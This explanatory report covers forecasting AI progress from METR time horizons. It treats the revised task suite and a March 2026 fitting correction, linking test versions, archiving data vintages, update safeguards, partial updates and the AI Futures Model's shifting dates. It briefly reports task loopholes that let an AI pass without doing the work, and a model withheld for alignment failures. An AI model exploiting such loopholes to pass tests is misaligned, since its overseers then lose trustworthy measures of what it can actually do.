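A forum analysis from February 2026 shows how one model can also change the estimates for others. The analysis aimed to predict METR's time horizons for GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 before METR published them. It added several benchmarks to Epoch's capability index, refitted the index, and related the scores to the known horizons of eight recent models. The first fit put Codex close to the 8.7 hours that the author's followers had guessed and Opus far above it, mostly because Opus scored high on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles.

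Google then released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a long list of benchmark results. When the author included them, ARC-AGI-2 appeared easier and SWE-bench Pro, a coding benchmark, appeared harder. Codex moved slightly ahead of Opus, although nobody had retested either, and Gemini took a clear lead at 11 hours. The author said the new data had substantially changed the results. He made his final predictions partly by judgement, allowing for developers' habit of publishing their best scores.

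METR's study of Anthropic compared recent progress on the company's own capability index with progress between March 2024 and October 2025. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had estimated a 1.7-fold acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR's estimate was higher, at 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8), because it included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. METR also cautioned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the acceleration.

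The unreleased models may also affect the choice of curve. The blogger thezvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos with no change in the underlying rate, but that the internal models rule this out. A single jump would bring all forecast dates forward by the same amount, while a faster rate would bring distant dates forward by more. Outsiders can't check which explanation is right, because Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

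With public data, a forecaster can easily check how much the forecast depends on any one model by refitting the trend once for each model, leaving that model out, and comparing the resulting dates. If one omission moves the date by more than the stated interval, the forecast depends mainly on the omitted model, and that model's measurement deserves a closer look before the new date is published.

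## Keeping an automatic update sound when the source changes

Leaving out one AI model at a time shows how much a forecast depends on a single measurement, but not what happens when the organisation behind the data remeasures many of the models with different tasks. METR did this in January 2026, and about a month later it corrected a calculation mistake. A program that downloaded the latest file and refitted its trend would have changed its forecast both times, although no AI model had changed.

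### From TH1 to TH1.1

METR added 73 tasks to the 170 in its original suite and removed 15, leaving 228. It also edited 53 of the tasks it kept, mostly to fix confusing instructions, scoring errors or loopholes that let an AI pass without doing the work. Only 102 tasks, or 45% of the new suite, stayed the same. METR replaced its own testing software, Vivaria, with Inspect, a widely used system from the UK AI Security Institute.

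Adding more long tasks narrowed the intervals for the best models. For Claude Opus 4.5, the top of the interval fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But METR has measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, compared with six of 14 in the old suite, so the lengths of most long tasks are estimates.

METR re-measured 14 of the 33 models that had TH1 values. Developers had withdrawn some of the others, and some were too far behind the frontier to affect the trend. METR's announcement gives both values for seven models:

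| Model | TH1 (minutes) | TH1.1 (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The values for early models fell and those for recent models rose, so the trend became steeper. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR fitted the two trends to slightly different sets of models, but that doesn't explain the change. Fitting only the seven models in the table gives a doubling time of 174 days with the old values and 138 with the new ones, also a drop of about a fifth.

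METR thinks the new tasks probably have a somewhat different mix of difficulty, because it had no strict rule for choosing them. It points out that the new horizons generally lie within the old intervals. This is weak reassurance, as METR partly acknowledges, because the intervals show how much a result might vary with an entirely new set of tasks, and the two suites share 155 tasks.

The revision has a large effect on a forecast. Going from Claude Opus 4.5 to a 167-hour task takes

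TH1: log2(10,020 ÷ 289) × 165.3 days = 846 days

TH1.1: log2(10,020 ÷ 320) × 130.8 days = 650 days

When counted from the model's release in November 2025, the forecast moves from March 2028 to September 2027. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, so a program that tracked only that figure would have reported no change.

### The March 2026 correction

METR's curve-fitting software included a penalty on steep slopes. Statisticians often add such penalties to prevent extreme fits, but this one made every curve slightly too shallow. METR found that it tended to raise the 50% horizons of the strongest models and lower those of the weakest, while 80% horizons were generally too low for all models.

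On 3 March, METR made the penalty too small to have any practical effect, which lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 20%. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 14.5 hours to 12 hours, 11 days after the higher value was published. Aigazine had reported an interval of six to nearly 98 hours for the earlier estimate.

The correction lowers the starting value, which can delay a forecast by up to six weeks. It can also change the doubling time, because it affects new models more than old ones. If it had cut Claude Opus 4.5's horizon by the full 20% and left the first GPT-4's unchanged, growth between the two would be about 5% slower. Applying that slowdown to the 131-day trend would bring the total delay for a 167-hour task to about 11 weeks.

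### Putting two versions on one scale

To link two versions of a test, a forecaster needs models measured on both, which test designers call anchors. The simplest link is a straight line through the anchors on a logarithmic scale:

log2(new horizon) = a + b × log2(old horizon)

If b is 1, the new version multiplies every horizon by the same factor, and the doubling time stays the same. If b is greater than 1, the gap between weak and strong models is wider on the new version, so horizons appear to grow faster.

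Costa fitted this line to seven systems and got a slope of 1.206, with a 95% interval of 1.021 to 1.390. Leaving out one system at a time gave slopes from 1.126 to 1.275. With a slope of 1.206, a doubling on TH1 becomes a 2.3-fold increase on TH1.1, and a doubling time of 165 days becomes 137 days.

Costa doesn't name his seven systems. The seven in the table above give a steeper slope of 1.26, which shortens 165 days to 131, the same as METR's own result. The slopes may differ because Costa took his TH1.1 values from METR's website in August, after the correction had lowered the strongest models' horizons relative to the weakest. If so, his slope reflects both the new tasks and the corrected calculation.

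A link also lets forecasters convert horizons that METR never re-measured. For example, Qwen 2.5 72B has a TH1 horizon of 5.2 minutes. The line through the seven models in the table converts this to 2.8 minutes on TH1.1, with a 90% range of 1.4 to 5.3 minutes. Copying the old value into the new series would make the model's horizon nearly twice as long as the best estimate from the conversion.

The anchors are badly spaced, however. Five have TH1 horizons between 56 and 289 minutes, and the other two are below nine minutes. Without the two versions of GPT-4, the slope drops to 1.03, and the revision looks like a simple 1.2-fold increase. The fall among weaker models still seems real, because GPT-4o, which isn't in the table, went from 9.2 minutes to about 5. But with no anchors between 10 and 50 minutes, we can't tell whether the relationship is a straight line there.

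Costa estimates that a link with seven anchors has an 80% chance of detecting that the slope differs from 1 only if the difference is at least about 25%. Detecting a 10% difference would take about 31 anchors, assuming the same noise and a similar spread of horizons. METR re-measured only 14 models, too few for a link with 31 anchors. Choosing anchors across the whole range of horizons would reduce the number needed.

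The link between two versions of a test also depends on the scale used for the scores. Costa compared MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, with its harder successor MMLU-Pro, using six systems that had taken both. The slope was 1.31 with plain percentages but 0.98 on the logistic scale, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%. The new test therefore appears to widen the gaps between models when scores are in percentages, but to leave them almost unchanged on the logistic scale. A forecaster should decide which scale the forecasting model will use before linking two versions, and fit the link on that scale.

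Good anchor models can also become unavailable. METR had to run two older OpenAI models on the new tasks with the old software because OpenAI was about to withdraw them. Open-weight models remain available to anyone who has downloaded them, and Costa recommends repeatedly testing a fixed panel of them, though none in his sample had a TH1.1 value.

Maintainers will need such links regularly. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the enlarged suite as nearly saturated within weeks of its release. In November, Kinniment and colleagues published results that included longer tasks. Before adding these results to a TH1.1 series, a maintainer should count the models with values on both versions and check whether they include both weak and strong models.

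### Keeping data vintages

Economists have dealt with changing data for decades. Statistical agencies publish an early estimate of a country's output, then revise it as more data come in. They also change definitions. In 2013, for example, the United States began counting research and development as investment, which changed its recorded output back to 1929.

Dean Croushore and Tom Stark described a solution in *A Real-Time Data Set for Macroeconomists* (2001). With the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, they assembled snapshots of the main US economic series as they stood in each quarter, starting in November 1965. A researcher can look up which figures a forecaster had at the time and how they were later revised. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis offers a similar archive, ALFRED, where users can look up a series as it stood on a given date.

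A forecaster can store each value in the AI data with the date the source published it and the date a later value replaced it. Claude Opus 4.6 would have no entry before 20 February 2026, an entry of 14.5 hours from then until 3 March, and an entry of 12 hours after that. The model's release date goes in a separate column and never changes.

METR keeps TH1 and TH1.1 side by side on its website, so the January revision is easy to study. The correction is harder to study because the update log's 3 March entry mentions a mistake but gives neither the old values nor the new ones. METR's public code repository may still have the earlier file, but saving a copy is safer than relying on that.

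Saving daily copies takes little storage. DataHub lists its file of all Epoch's AI models at 5.72 MB, so a year of copies would take up about 2 GB. Costa's study is a good example of an archive. He froze his evidence on 12 August 2026, recorded releases, results and corrections as separately dated events, and published scripts that rebuild every table and figure from the saved files.

### A warning from Google Flu Trends

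Google Flu Trends is a well-known case of a forecasting model that went wrong while its input data kept arriving on time. Google launched it in 2008 to estimate from people's searches how many Americans were seeing a doctor with flu-like symptoms. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) collected the same information from clinics but took about two weeks to publish it.

Google Flu Trends missed the first wave of swine flu in 2009, and Google revised the model. According to *The Parable of Google Flu* by David Lazer, Ryan Kennedy and colleagues (2014), the revised model's estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011, and in early 2013 they were more than double the CDC's figures. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

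Lazer and colleagues think changes to Google's search engine were partly responsible. Google had started suggesting related searches and showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms. Both changes could increase flu searches even if flu itself didn't increase. Outsiders couldn't confirm this because Google never published the full list of search terms in the model. Heavy news coverage of flu may also have increased searches.

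The errors would have been easy to catch, because the same kind of error occurred week after week and could soon be checked against the CDC's figures. Lazer and colleagues found that even three-week-old CDC data predicted current flu levels better than Google's model did. Forecasters of AI progress can't check their forecasts this quickly. If a revised time horizon moves a forecast from 2028 to 2027, they may have to wait more than a year to find out which date was closer, so they need to catch changes in the source when they happen.

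### An update procedure

The following procedure would have caught both of METR's changes:

1. Save the file exactly as downloaded, with the date, the source's documentation and the version of the forecasting code.
2. Compare the columns, units and definitions with those in the previous copy, and stop if anything the model uses is missing or different.
3. List every row that someone has added, changed or deleted, matching rows by version identifier.
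4. Run the same code on the old data and the new data.
5. Attribute the shift in the forecast by introducing one change at a time.
6. Publish automatically only if the shift is below a threshold set in advance. Otherwise, keep the previous forecast online with a note, and have a person look at the change.

Files from the same source can have different columns. In DataHub's copy of Epoch's data, the file of all models has a column for how Epoch estimated the training compute, but the file of notable models doesn't. A program that switched to the notable models file could no longer filter out estimates based on benchmark scores. The file of frontier models has three separate columns for the size of the training dataset, so a program that searches for a column by part of its name could pick the wrong one.

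A definition can also change while the column name stays the same. Epoch AI redefined its confidence labels in terms of 90% intervals in June 2024, and in May 2025 it changed the formula for the power used in training. An automatic check of names and number formats would miss both changes, so it's worth saving the documentation along with the data.

**Changed rows.** Epoch's changelog can't replace a row-by-row comparison, because it records changes to the documentation, not to individual models. For instance, it doesn't include the sixfold rise in Epoch's figure for GPT-4.5. The "Last modified" column helps to find edited rows but doesn't show what changed, and when a row is deleted, its date is deleted too.

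In the January revision, a program that read only the new TH1.1 results would have lost 19 of the 33 models. Most forecasting code would accept the shorter table without raising an error. The update should stop when many models disappear, even if the new forecast looks reasonable.

**Attributing the shift.** The 196-day shift in January had two parts, the new starting value and the new doubling time.

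| Data | Starting horizon | Doubling time | Time to 167 hours | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 289 minutes | 165.3 days | 846 days | – |
| New starting value only | 320 minutes | 165.3 days | 821 days | −24 days |
| New doubling time as well | 320 minutes | 130.8 days | 650 days | −171 days |

Changing the doubling time first would attribute −177 days to the doubling time and −19 to the starting value. The order makes little difference here, but it can matter much more. METR's results for o3 show this for the effects of new tasks and new software. Introducing the tasks first raises o3's horizon from 94 minutes to 116, and the software then adds only 3 minutes. Introducing the software first lowers the horizon to 78 minutes, and the tasks then add 41. A maintainer should try both orders and report the range if the results differ.

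Updating less often makes it harder to tell why a forecast changed. Someone who downloaded METR's data at the end of December and again at the end of March would have found the new suite, the corrected calculation and results for four more models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. It is safest to apply the revised results for existing models first, refit, and then add the new models. The first shift in the forecast then comes from better or different measurement of old models, and the second from new evidence about AI progress.

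It makes sense to set a lower limit on automatic forecast shifts for revisions to old models' results than for new models. A new model with twice the expected horizon could bring a forecast forward by four months or more, and that shift may be warranted. A revision shouldn't normally move the date much. For a forecast of month-long tasks, a maintainer might start by allowing automatic shifts of up to 120 days from new models but only 30 days from revisions. The 30-day limit would have stopped the January update and probably the March one too.

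A limit on the forecast date alone isn't enough, because it can miss revisions that cancel out. The doubling time since 2019 didn't change in January, even though the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by more than half and GPT-5's rose by 55%. A second rule could hold the update if any existing value changes by more than 10%.

After a hold, the maintainer can accept the new data, link it to the old series, or stay with the old version. The last option only works temporarily. METR's TH1 series, for example, ends in November 2025, so a program that still used it would get no data on newer models.

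### Sources that close and copies that lag

Some sources stop altogether. Papers with Code was a website that collected benchmark results from research papers into public leaderboards. Its owner, Meta, closed it in July 2025 and redirected visitors to GitHub. A redirect can be worse than an error message for an automatic update, because the download appears to succeed. The program may then find no results in the new page and keep using the old ones. Epoch also retired its GPU clusters dataset, but left the old file available.

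When a source closes, the maintainer should keep the last copy, record the date when coverage ended, and look for a replacement that overlaps with it. The overlapping data can then be used to link the two series. If the sources don't overlap, the maintainer should keep the two series separate, because joining them end to end would treat the difference between the sources as a change in AI.

A copy of a dataset can stay online but go out of date. DataHub says its web addresses are permanent and safe to build into programs, but the files at those addresses are dated 19 March 2026, and DataHub describes their coverage as ending in 2025. A program could download the files successfully every night and still miss every newer model. It should check the newest release date in the data as well as whether the download worked.

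The same check can detect when a source has stopped publishing updates. Between March 2025 and May 2026, METR never went more than 72 days without adding a model to its time-horizon page. An alarm set to 72 days would have gone off on 19 July 2026, following the entry of 8 May. The alarm wouldn't identify the cause, which might be a staff shortage, trouble measuring the latest models or work on a new test, but it would still be a reason for the maintainer to widen the forecast's uncertainty until new measurements arrive.

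## Deciding how far new data should move the forecast

A new measurement can pass every check and still be too noisy to justify changing the forecast much. The forecaster can refit the trend to all the data, give recent models more weight, or move the previous estimate partway towards the new value.

### Refitting, reweighting and partial updates

A full refit gives every model the same weight, whatever its age. It is the easiest rule to reproduce, but it responds slowly when the pace of progress changes. Giving recent models more weight makes the forecast respond sooner. A common scheme halves a model's weight each time a fixed period, the half-life, passes:

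weight = 0.5^(age ÷ half-life)

If a new model appears every three months, a fit with a 12-month half-life effectively uses about 12 models. A six-month half-life reduces that to about six, so one unusual model has much more influence.

Weighting recent models heavily also assumes that the recent pace will last. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, a forum post about METR's January revision, estimated that time horizons were growing about 10x a year, compared with 3x before 2024. But it predicted that the slower pace would return in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute spending. At 10x a year, reaching a target 30 times the present horizon would take 1.5 years. It would take 1.9 years if growth dropped to 3.3x after a year, and 2.8 years if it dropped immediately.

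A partial update starts from a prior, which is the forecaster's estimate before the new measurement arrived:

new estimate = prior + w × (measurement − prior)

w = prior variance ÷ (prior variance + measurement variance)

The less precise the measurement, the smaller the weight w. For time horizons, all these quantities should be on a logarithmic scale.

For example, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes, so a doubling time of 131 days predicts a horizon of about 8 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out some ten weeks later. If the forecaster's 90% interval was 4 to 16 hours, or one doubling either way, the standard deviation is 0.61 doublings. METR's corrected estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 66 hours, equivalent to a standard deviation of about 0.95 doublings.

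w = 0.61² ÷ (0.61² + 0.95²) = 0.29

The measurement is 0.58 doublings above the prediction, so the estimate rises by 0.29 × 0.58 = 0.17 doublings, to 9 hours. This makes the forecast date 22 days earlier. Accepting the 12-hour measurement at face value would make it 77 days earlier.

The right weight could be higher than 29%, because METR tested both models on largely the same tasks, so some of the errors cancel when a forecaster compares them. It could also be lower, because a single model can be well above the trend without the trend having changed.

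### Entering "at least 16 hours"

METR's lower bound for Claude Mythos Preview needs different treatment. Statisticians call such a value a censored observation. Instead of asking how likely a reading of exactly 16 hours would be, the forecaster asks how likely a reading of 16 hours or more would be if the true horizon were h:

probability = Φ(log2(h ÷ 16) ÷ 0.95)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and 0.95 is the measurement error from the previous example. METR would get such a reading 15% of the time if the true horizon were 8 hours, 50% of the time if it were 16 hours, and 98% of the time if it were 64 hours. The probability hardly changes above 64 hours, so the reading is evidence against short horizons but can't distinguish 64 hours from 640.

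Suppose the trend predicted 12 hours for Mythos Preview, again with a 90% interval of one doubling either way. The updated estimate depends on how the forecaster enters the value.

| How the forecaster enters the value | Updated horizon | Forecast moves forward by |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves it out | 12 hours | 0 days |
| Exactly 16 hours | 13 hours | 16 days |
| A noisy reading of 16 hours or more | 15 hours | 45 days |
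| A true horizon of 16 hours or more | 21 hours | 102 days |

The last row is right only if METR's lower bound can't be wrong. The third row is safer, since noise in the tasks and human completion times affects the bound too. Standard survival analysis software accepts values of this kind, so a forecaster doesn't need to write special code.

A forecaster should keep estimates from other sources separate from METR's bound. For example, *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* converted Mythos Preview's jump on a capability index into a horizon of 87 hours. METR's bound is compatible with that figure, but also with 20 hours or 500. The 87 hours should go in its own column as an index-based estimate. If a forecaster entered it as a METR measurement and also used the index in the forecast, the same benchmark results would count twice.

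### What moved the April 2026 forecast

The April 2026 update to the AI Futures Model combined measurements with judgement. Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. The AI Futures Project gave several reasons. It had switched to TH1.1 and added Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo had shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He had also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon required for an automated coder, from three years of work to one.

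A calculation that assumes a constant doubling time gives a rough idea of how much each change mattered. It is much simpler than the group's model, which allows for changes in compute growth, help from AI and doublings that get faster. The calculation assumes that the best 80% horizon is 1.5 hours and a working year is 2,000 hours.

| Assumptions | Doublings needed | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Three years of work, doubling every 5.5 months | 12.0 | 66 months |
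| Three years of work, doubling every 4 months | 12.0 | 48 months |
| One year of work, doubling every 4 months | 10.4 | 42 months |

The shorter doubling time accounts for 18 of the 24 months, and the lower requirement accounts for 6. If the lower requirement is applied first, the split is 16 and 9, which don't add up to 24 because of rounding. New models also raise the starting horizon, but this has less effect. An increase from 1 hour to 1.5 hours would move the forecast about three months earlier at the old doubling time.

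Counting 42 months from April 2026 gives October 2029, more than a year later than Kokotajlo's actual median. The table is therefore useful for comparing the causes but not for reproducing his forecast.

Even the change in doubling time only partly reflected new evidence about AI. The group gave three reasons for it: the faster trend in TH1.1, the new models' results, and further analysis of the existing data. Only the new models' results were evidence that AI had continued to improve quickly. Lifland had the same data and chose 4.5 months, which would add six months to the wait in the second row.

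Kokotajlo said he lowered the requirement because Opus 4.6 was so impressive. The model was also one of the new data points, so it influenced the forecast twice. That is reasonable if Opus 4.6 was more useful in practice than its measured horizon suggested, because a shorter horizon might then be enough to replace programmers. It is double counting if he was impressed by the same abilities that METR had measured. One check is whether he would have raised the requirement if a model with the same horizon had been disappointing in practice.

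### Do three methods agree independently?

The lack of a clear required horizon was one reason why Lifland and colleagues added two methods in August 2026. The one they prefer uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. An uplift of 1 means no benefit, so they assume that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median inputs were a present uplift of 2x, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20x for an automated coder:

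wait = 5 months × log2((20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1)) = 21 months

This puts the automated coder in May 2028. The method avoids having to choose a required time horizon, but it depends on the present uplift, which nobody knows with much confidence. Kokotajlo took 1.04x, the low end of a METR study of developers, as roughly the minimum. METR thinks the study underestimates the benefit, because some developers declined to take part or left out some of their work. At the high end, an Anthropic staff survey in April had a geometric mean of 4x. With the other inputs unchanged, using 1.04x moves the forecast to April 2030, and using 4x moves it to September 2027.

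*Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd) doubts the size of the Anthropic figure because METR had found that software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI helped them. Knowing about that result may affect people's answers. In METR's (2026) survey, METR staff reported the smallest benefit of any group.

METR's survey also suggests slower growth than Kokotajlo assumed. Respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, which implies that the gain above 1 doubles about every seven months. Using that doubling time in the formula would move the forecast for the automated coder to about January 2029. However, value isn't the same as coding speed, and respondents estimated the 2025 figure from memory.

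The other new method uses revenue. Lifland and colleagues found that the leading AI company's revenue had risen tenfold for every 15-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index is currently growing by 15 points a year, which implies tenfold annual revenue growth, but they expected a slowdown and used fivefold to sevenfold. They also had to guess how much revenue a company would have when it first built an automated coder.

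Kokotajlo was struck that the uplift, revenue and time-horizon methods "independently" gave him basically the same date. He had guessed the inputs before anyone calculated the results, so he didn't simply adjust them until the dates matched. The group acknowledged that its members might still have chosen inputs that favoured their existing views. Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before he set his own uplift inputs.

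The methods also share the model's projection of effective compute, so if that projection grows too fast, all three dates will be too early. If the errors in the three methods had a correlation of 0.7, a value chosen for illustration, the methods together would provide only as much information as 1.25 independent ones.

The agreement therefore shows mainly that Kokotajlo's guesses were consistent with each other. The uplift method alone can give dates more than two and a half years apart with inputs from published studies and surveys. A stronger test would have different people choose the inputs for each method without seeing one another's results. Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident and moved his forecast only one month earlier than the model's. That one-month change came from a separate comparison with AI 2027, which *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026)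 describes in detail.

### Counting AI's help twice

The August update also replaced an approximation that had begun to count AI's help twice. The AI Futures Model requires an estimate of how much the time horizon grows with each tenfold increase in effective compute. The old version compared the observed horizon growth with the growth in effective compute that human researchers would have achieved alone. But AI was already helping them, so the observed horizon growth included AI's contribution.

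Suppose horizons double three times a year. Effective compute grows by 1.25 orders of magnitude a year with AI's help and would grow by one order without it.

| Calculation | Doublings per order of magnitude | Projected doublings per year | Time for 10 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3 ÷ 1.25 = 2.4 | 2.4 × 1.25 = 3 | 40 months |
| Double count | 3 ÷ 1 = 3 | 3 × 1.25 = 3.75 | 32 months |

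The growth projected in the second row is faster than anyone has observed, even before allowing for any future increase in AI's help. The error is small if AI contributes little, but if AI made research 1.7 times as fast, the error would cut the projected wait from 40 months to 24.

Someone extending a simple trend can also count AI's help twice. If horizons currently double every four months, that rate already includes whatever help AI gives today. A forecaster who expects AI to contribute more should add only the effect of the increase.

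### METR's study of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the most direct evidence of AI speeding up research at a leading company. From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff examined internal data on training, compute, staffing and unreleased models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the assessment took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people and included about 15 interviews. METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic let METR staff use its models for free.

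METR's main conclusion, that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its earlier rate, applies to well-specified tasks. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. It attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty, and thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025.

The measured acceleration also depends on how METR analyzed the data. Growth on Anthropic's own capability index had increased 1.9-fold, but alternative analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, the gap may have arisen because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later acceleration, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

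A forecast for Anthropic and a forecast for the whole industry should therefore use different figures. If an index had been rising by 15 points a year, a 20-point gain would take 16 months at the old rate, 11 months if progress were 1.4 times as fast and 8 months if it were 1.9 times as fast. These multipliers apply to the rate before October 2025, so applying them to a trend that already includes 2026 models would count part of the acceleration twice.

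Anthropic had the right to redact evidence and redacted most of the key evidence, but METR could disclose the redactions and publish its overall conclusions. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that explaining exactly what was driving the acceleration would reveal commercially sensitive information and might help other companies go faster too.

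Anthropic's earlier public account was not a good substitute. METR found that the company's August risk report understated the acceleration then under way, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research by mid-July.

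Staff estimates of an even larger effect are a poor input for a forecast. Employees who used Anthropic's best internal model reported being around 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. With 12x as the input, Kokotajlo's uplift formula would give a forecast of an automated coder within four months. Infobae reports that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little effort in informal polls and an individual's gain doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

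Naam found slower progress in real research work, but his finding is also inconclusive because he used little or no data from Anthropic, which hadn't published anything as detailed as OpenAI had. Both findings could be right if AI is improving faster on well-specified tasks than on messy ones.

### Responding to a surprising result

In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues interpreted METR's findings to mean that AI was speeding up progress by 1.7x. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given a speed-up that large by November less than a 4% chance. They kept the model but selected only the simulated futures that already had a 1.7x speed-up. In those simulations, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. When they also required the speed-up to have been 1.2x in May, the dates became later. Simpler extrapolations mostly gave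 dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

Selecting simulations this way gives METR's central estimate a lot of influence, although METR would not have been surprised by a total acceleration of only 1.3x. A partial update changes the forecast less. Suppose the old model's median speed-up was 1.25x, with a 4% chance of 1.7x or more, and METR estimates 1.7x, with a 90% interval of 1.2x to 2.4x. METR's estimate then gets a weight of 41%, and the new estimate is about 1.4x.

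But such a surprising result is also a reason to trust the old model less. Doubling its standard deviation would raise the weight on METR's estimate to 74% and the new speed-up to about 1.6x. The forecaster can't use the formula to choose between these answers, because it requires already knowing how reliable the model is. Lifland and colleagues examined their model's parameters and structure to find what had gone wrong, but reached no strong conclusion.

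### Unreleased models and pauses

METR's study included three recent models that public datasets lack. The Indian Express reports that one finished training in July, another in August or September, and the third in September or October. None was public when METR published its report in November.

If companies always waited three months before releasing a model, public data would be three months behind but would still show the right growth rate. A growing delay also makes growth look slower. If the delay between training and release increases from one month to five over a year, 12 months of progress inside the company will take 16 months to appear in public, and a true doubling time of four months will look like 5.3 months.

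A model that is never released leaves a gap in the data. thezvi reports in *AI #188* that OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of alignment failures, meaning it didn't reliably behave as intended. OpenAI did release GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model that it described as approaching Astra's quality. To anyone tracking only releases, OpenAI's progress might have seemed to stall until GPT-6.2 Astra came out. A maintainer should record the withheld model as a missing value and note why it is missing.

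A training pause is different because it can slow progress itself. If horizons double every four months during training and a company pauses training for two months in a year, the measured doubling time for that year will be 4.8 months. To estimate the underlying pace, the forecaster can leave the paused months out of the time axis. To predict a calendar date, they have to add any pauses they expect.

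Whether a pause should move the forecast depends on what the forecast assumes. Since August, the AI Futures Project has published dates that assume the fastest technically feasible progress, so a voluntary pause is no reason to move them. A pause should move a forecast of when an AI system will actually exist.

Better data from companies would help. In *AI #197*, thezvi reports that OpenAI has published how the perplexity of its base models has changed over time. OpenAI suggests tracking progress with perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text (lower is better). This measure would not depend on release dates, but forecasters would still have to find out how lower perplexity relates to useful work.

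### Judgement or mechanical fitting?

The blogger titotal published a long critique of the timelines model behind AI 2027, and Lifland replied on behalf of himself and Kokotajlo. Much of their disagreement was about how far a forecaster should go beyond the data. titotal objected that the model had very little empirical validation, and in particular that nothing in the data supported its faster-than-exponential growth in time horizons and that the choice of curve was arbitrary.

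Lifland agreed that the exact curve was fairly arbitrary and that more validation would be good. But he argued that a forecast has to include important effects even when nobody has measured them. Leaving out faster-than-exponential growth is also an assumption, and he had given that kind of growth only a 45% probability in the original model.

Their argument over RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, shows why a mechanical fit can be wrong. titotal criticised the group for using judgement instead of the fitted S-shaped curve to predict when AI would reach the top scores. Lifland replied that the curve levelled off at a score of 0.5, although reference solutions were already known to score 1.0. Rejecting that ceiling made sense because the forecasters had reliable information that was not used in the curve fit.

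titotal also found real mistakes. Lifland conceded that a graph the group had shared did not represent the model's typical path, and he dropped one of the arguments for faster-than-exponential growth. The group paid titotal $500. A reader of the exchange raised a further problem that Lifland partly accepted. If forecasters choose a sensitive curve and then pick the parameters that feel right, the calculation may do little more than express their original opinion.

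By his own later view, Lifland's judgement improved one of his forecasts and moved another in the wrong direction. When the old model's median for the superhuman coder was December 2028, his instinct was to say 2030, which he later thought looked more accurate. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, he also moved the new model's forecast later, from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes and possible shortages of training data. By April 2026 he was back to mid-2030 for an automated coder, and in November he expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

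Mechanical fitting is the better default for quantities with plenty of data, such as the past doubling time. Forecasters have to use judgement for the time horizon an automated coder needs, because no dataset contains the answer. They can make that judgement easier to check by publishing the model's result before and after each adjustment, with the reason for the change and the evidence that would reverse it. For the April update, this record would have listed Kokotajlo's new doubling time and his lower time-horizon requirement separately, and shown that Opus 4.6 had influenced both.

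## Testing the updated model against what happened

A forecasting model can fit past data closely and still predict badly, because whoever fitted it already knew the results. A backtest is a fairer check. The forecaster picks an earlier date, makes a forecast using only the data available then, and compares it with what happened.

### How to run a backtest

The forecaster has to choose the method before testing it, including which AI models count, how far back the data go and which curve to fit. Someone who tries twenty versions and reports the most accurate one has only fitted the method to past results again. Each forecast then uses the data as they stood on its date, which leaves out models that were already on sale but that nobody had tested. The forecaster also has to test a naive forecast in the same way, because a complicated method is worth maintaining only if it beats a simple one.

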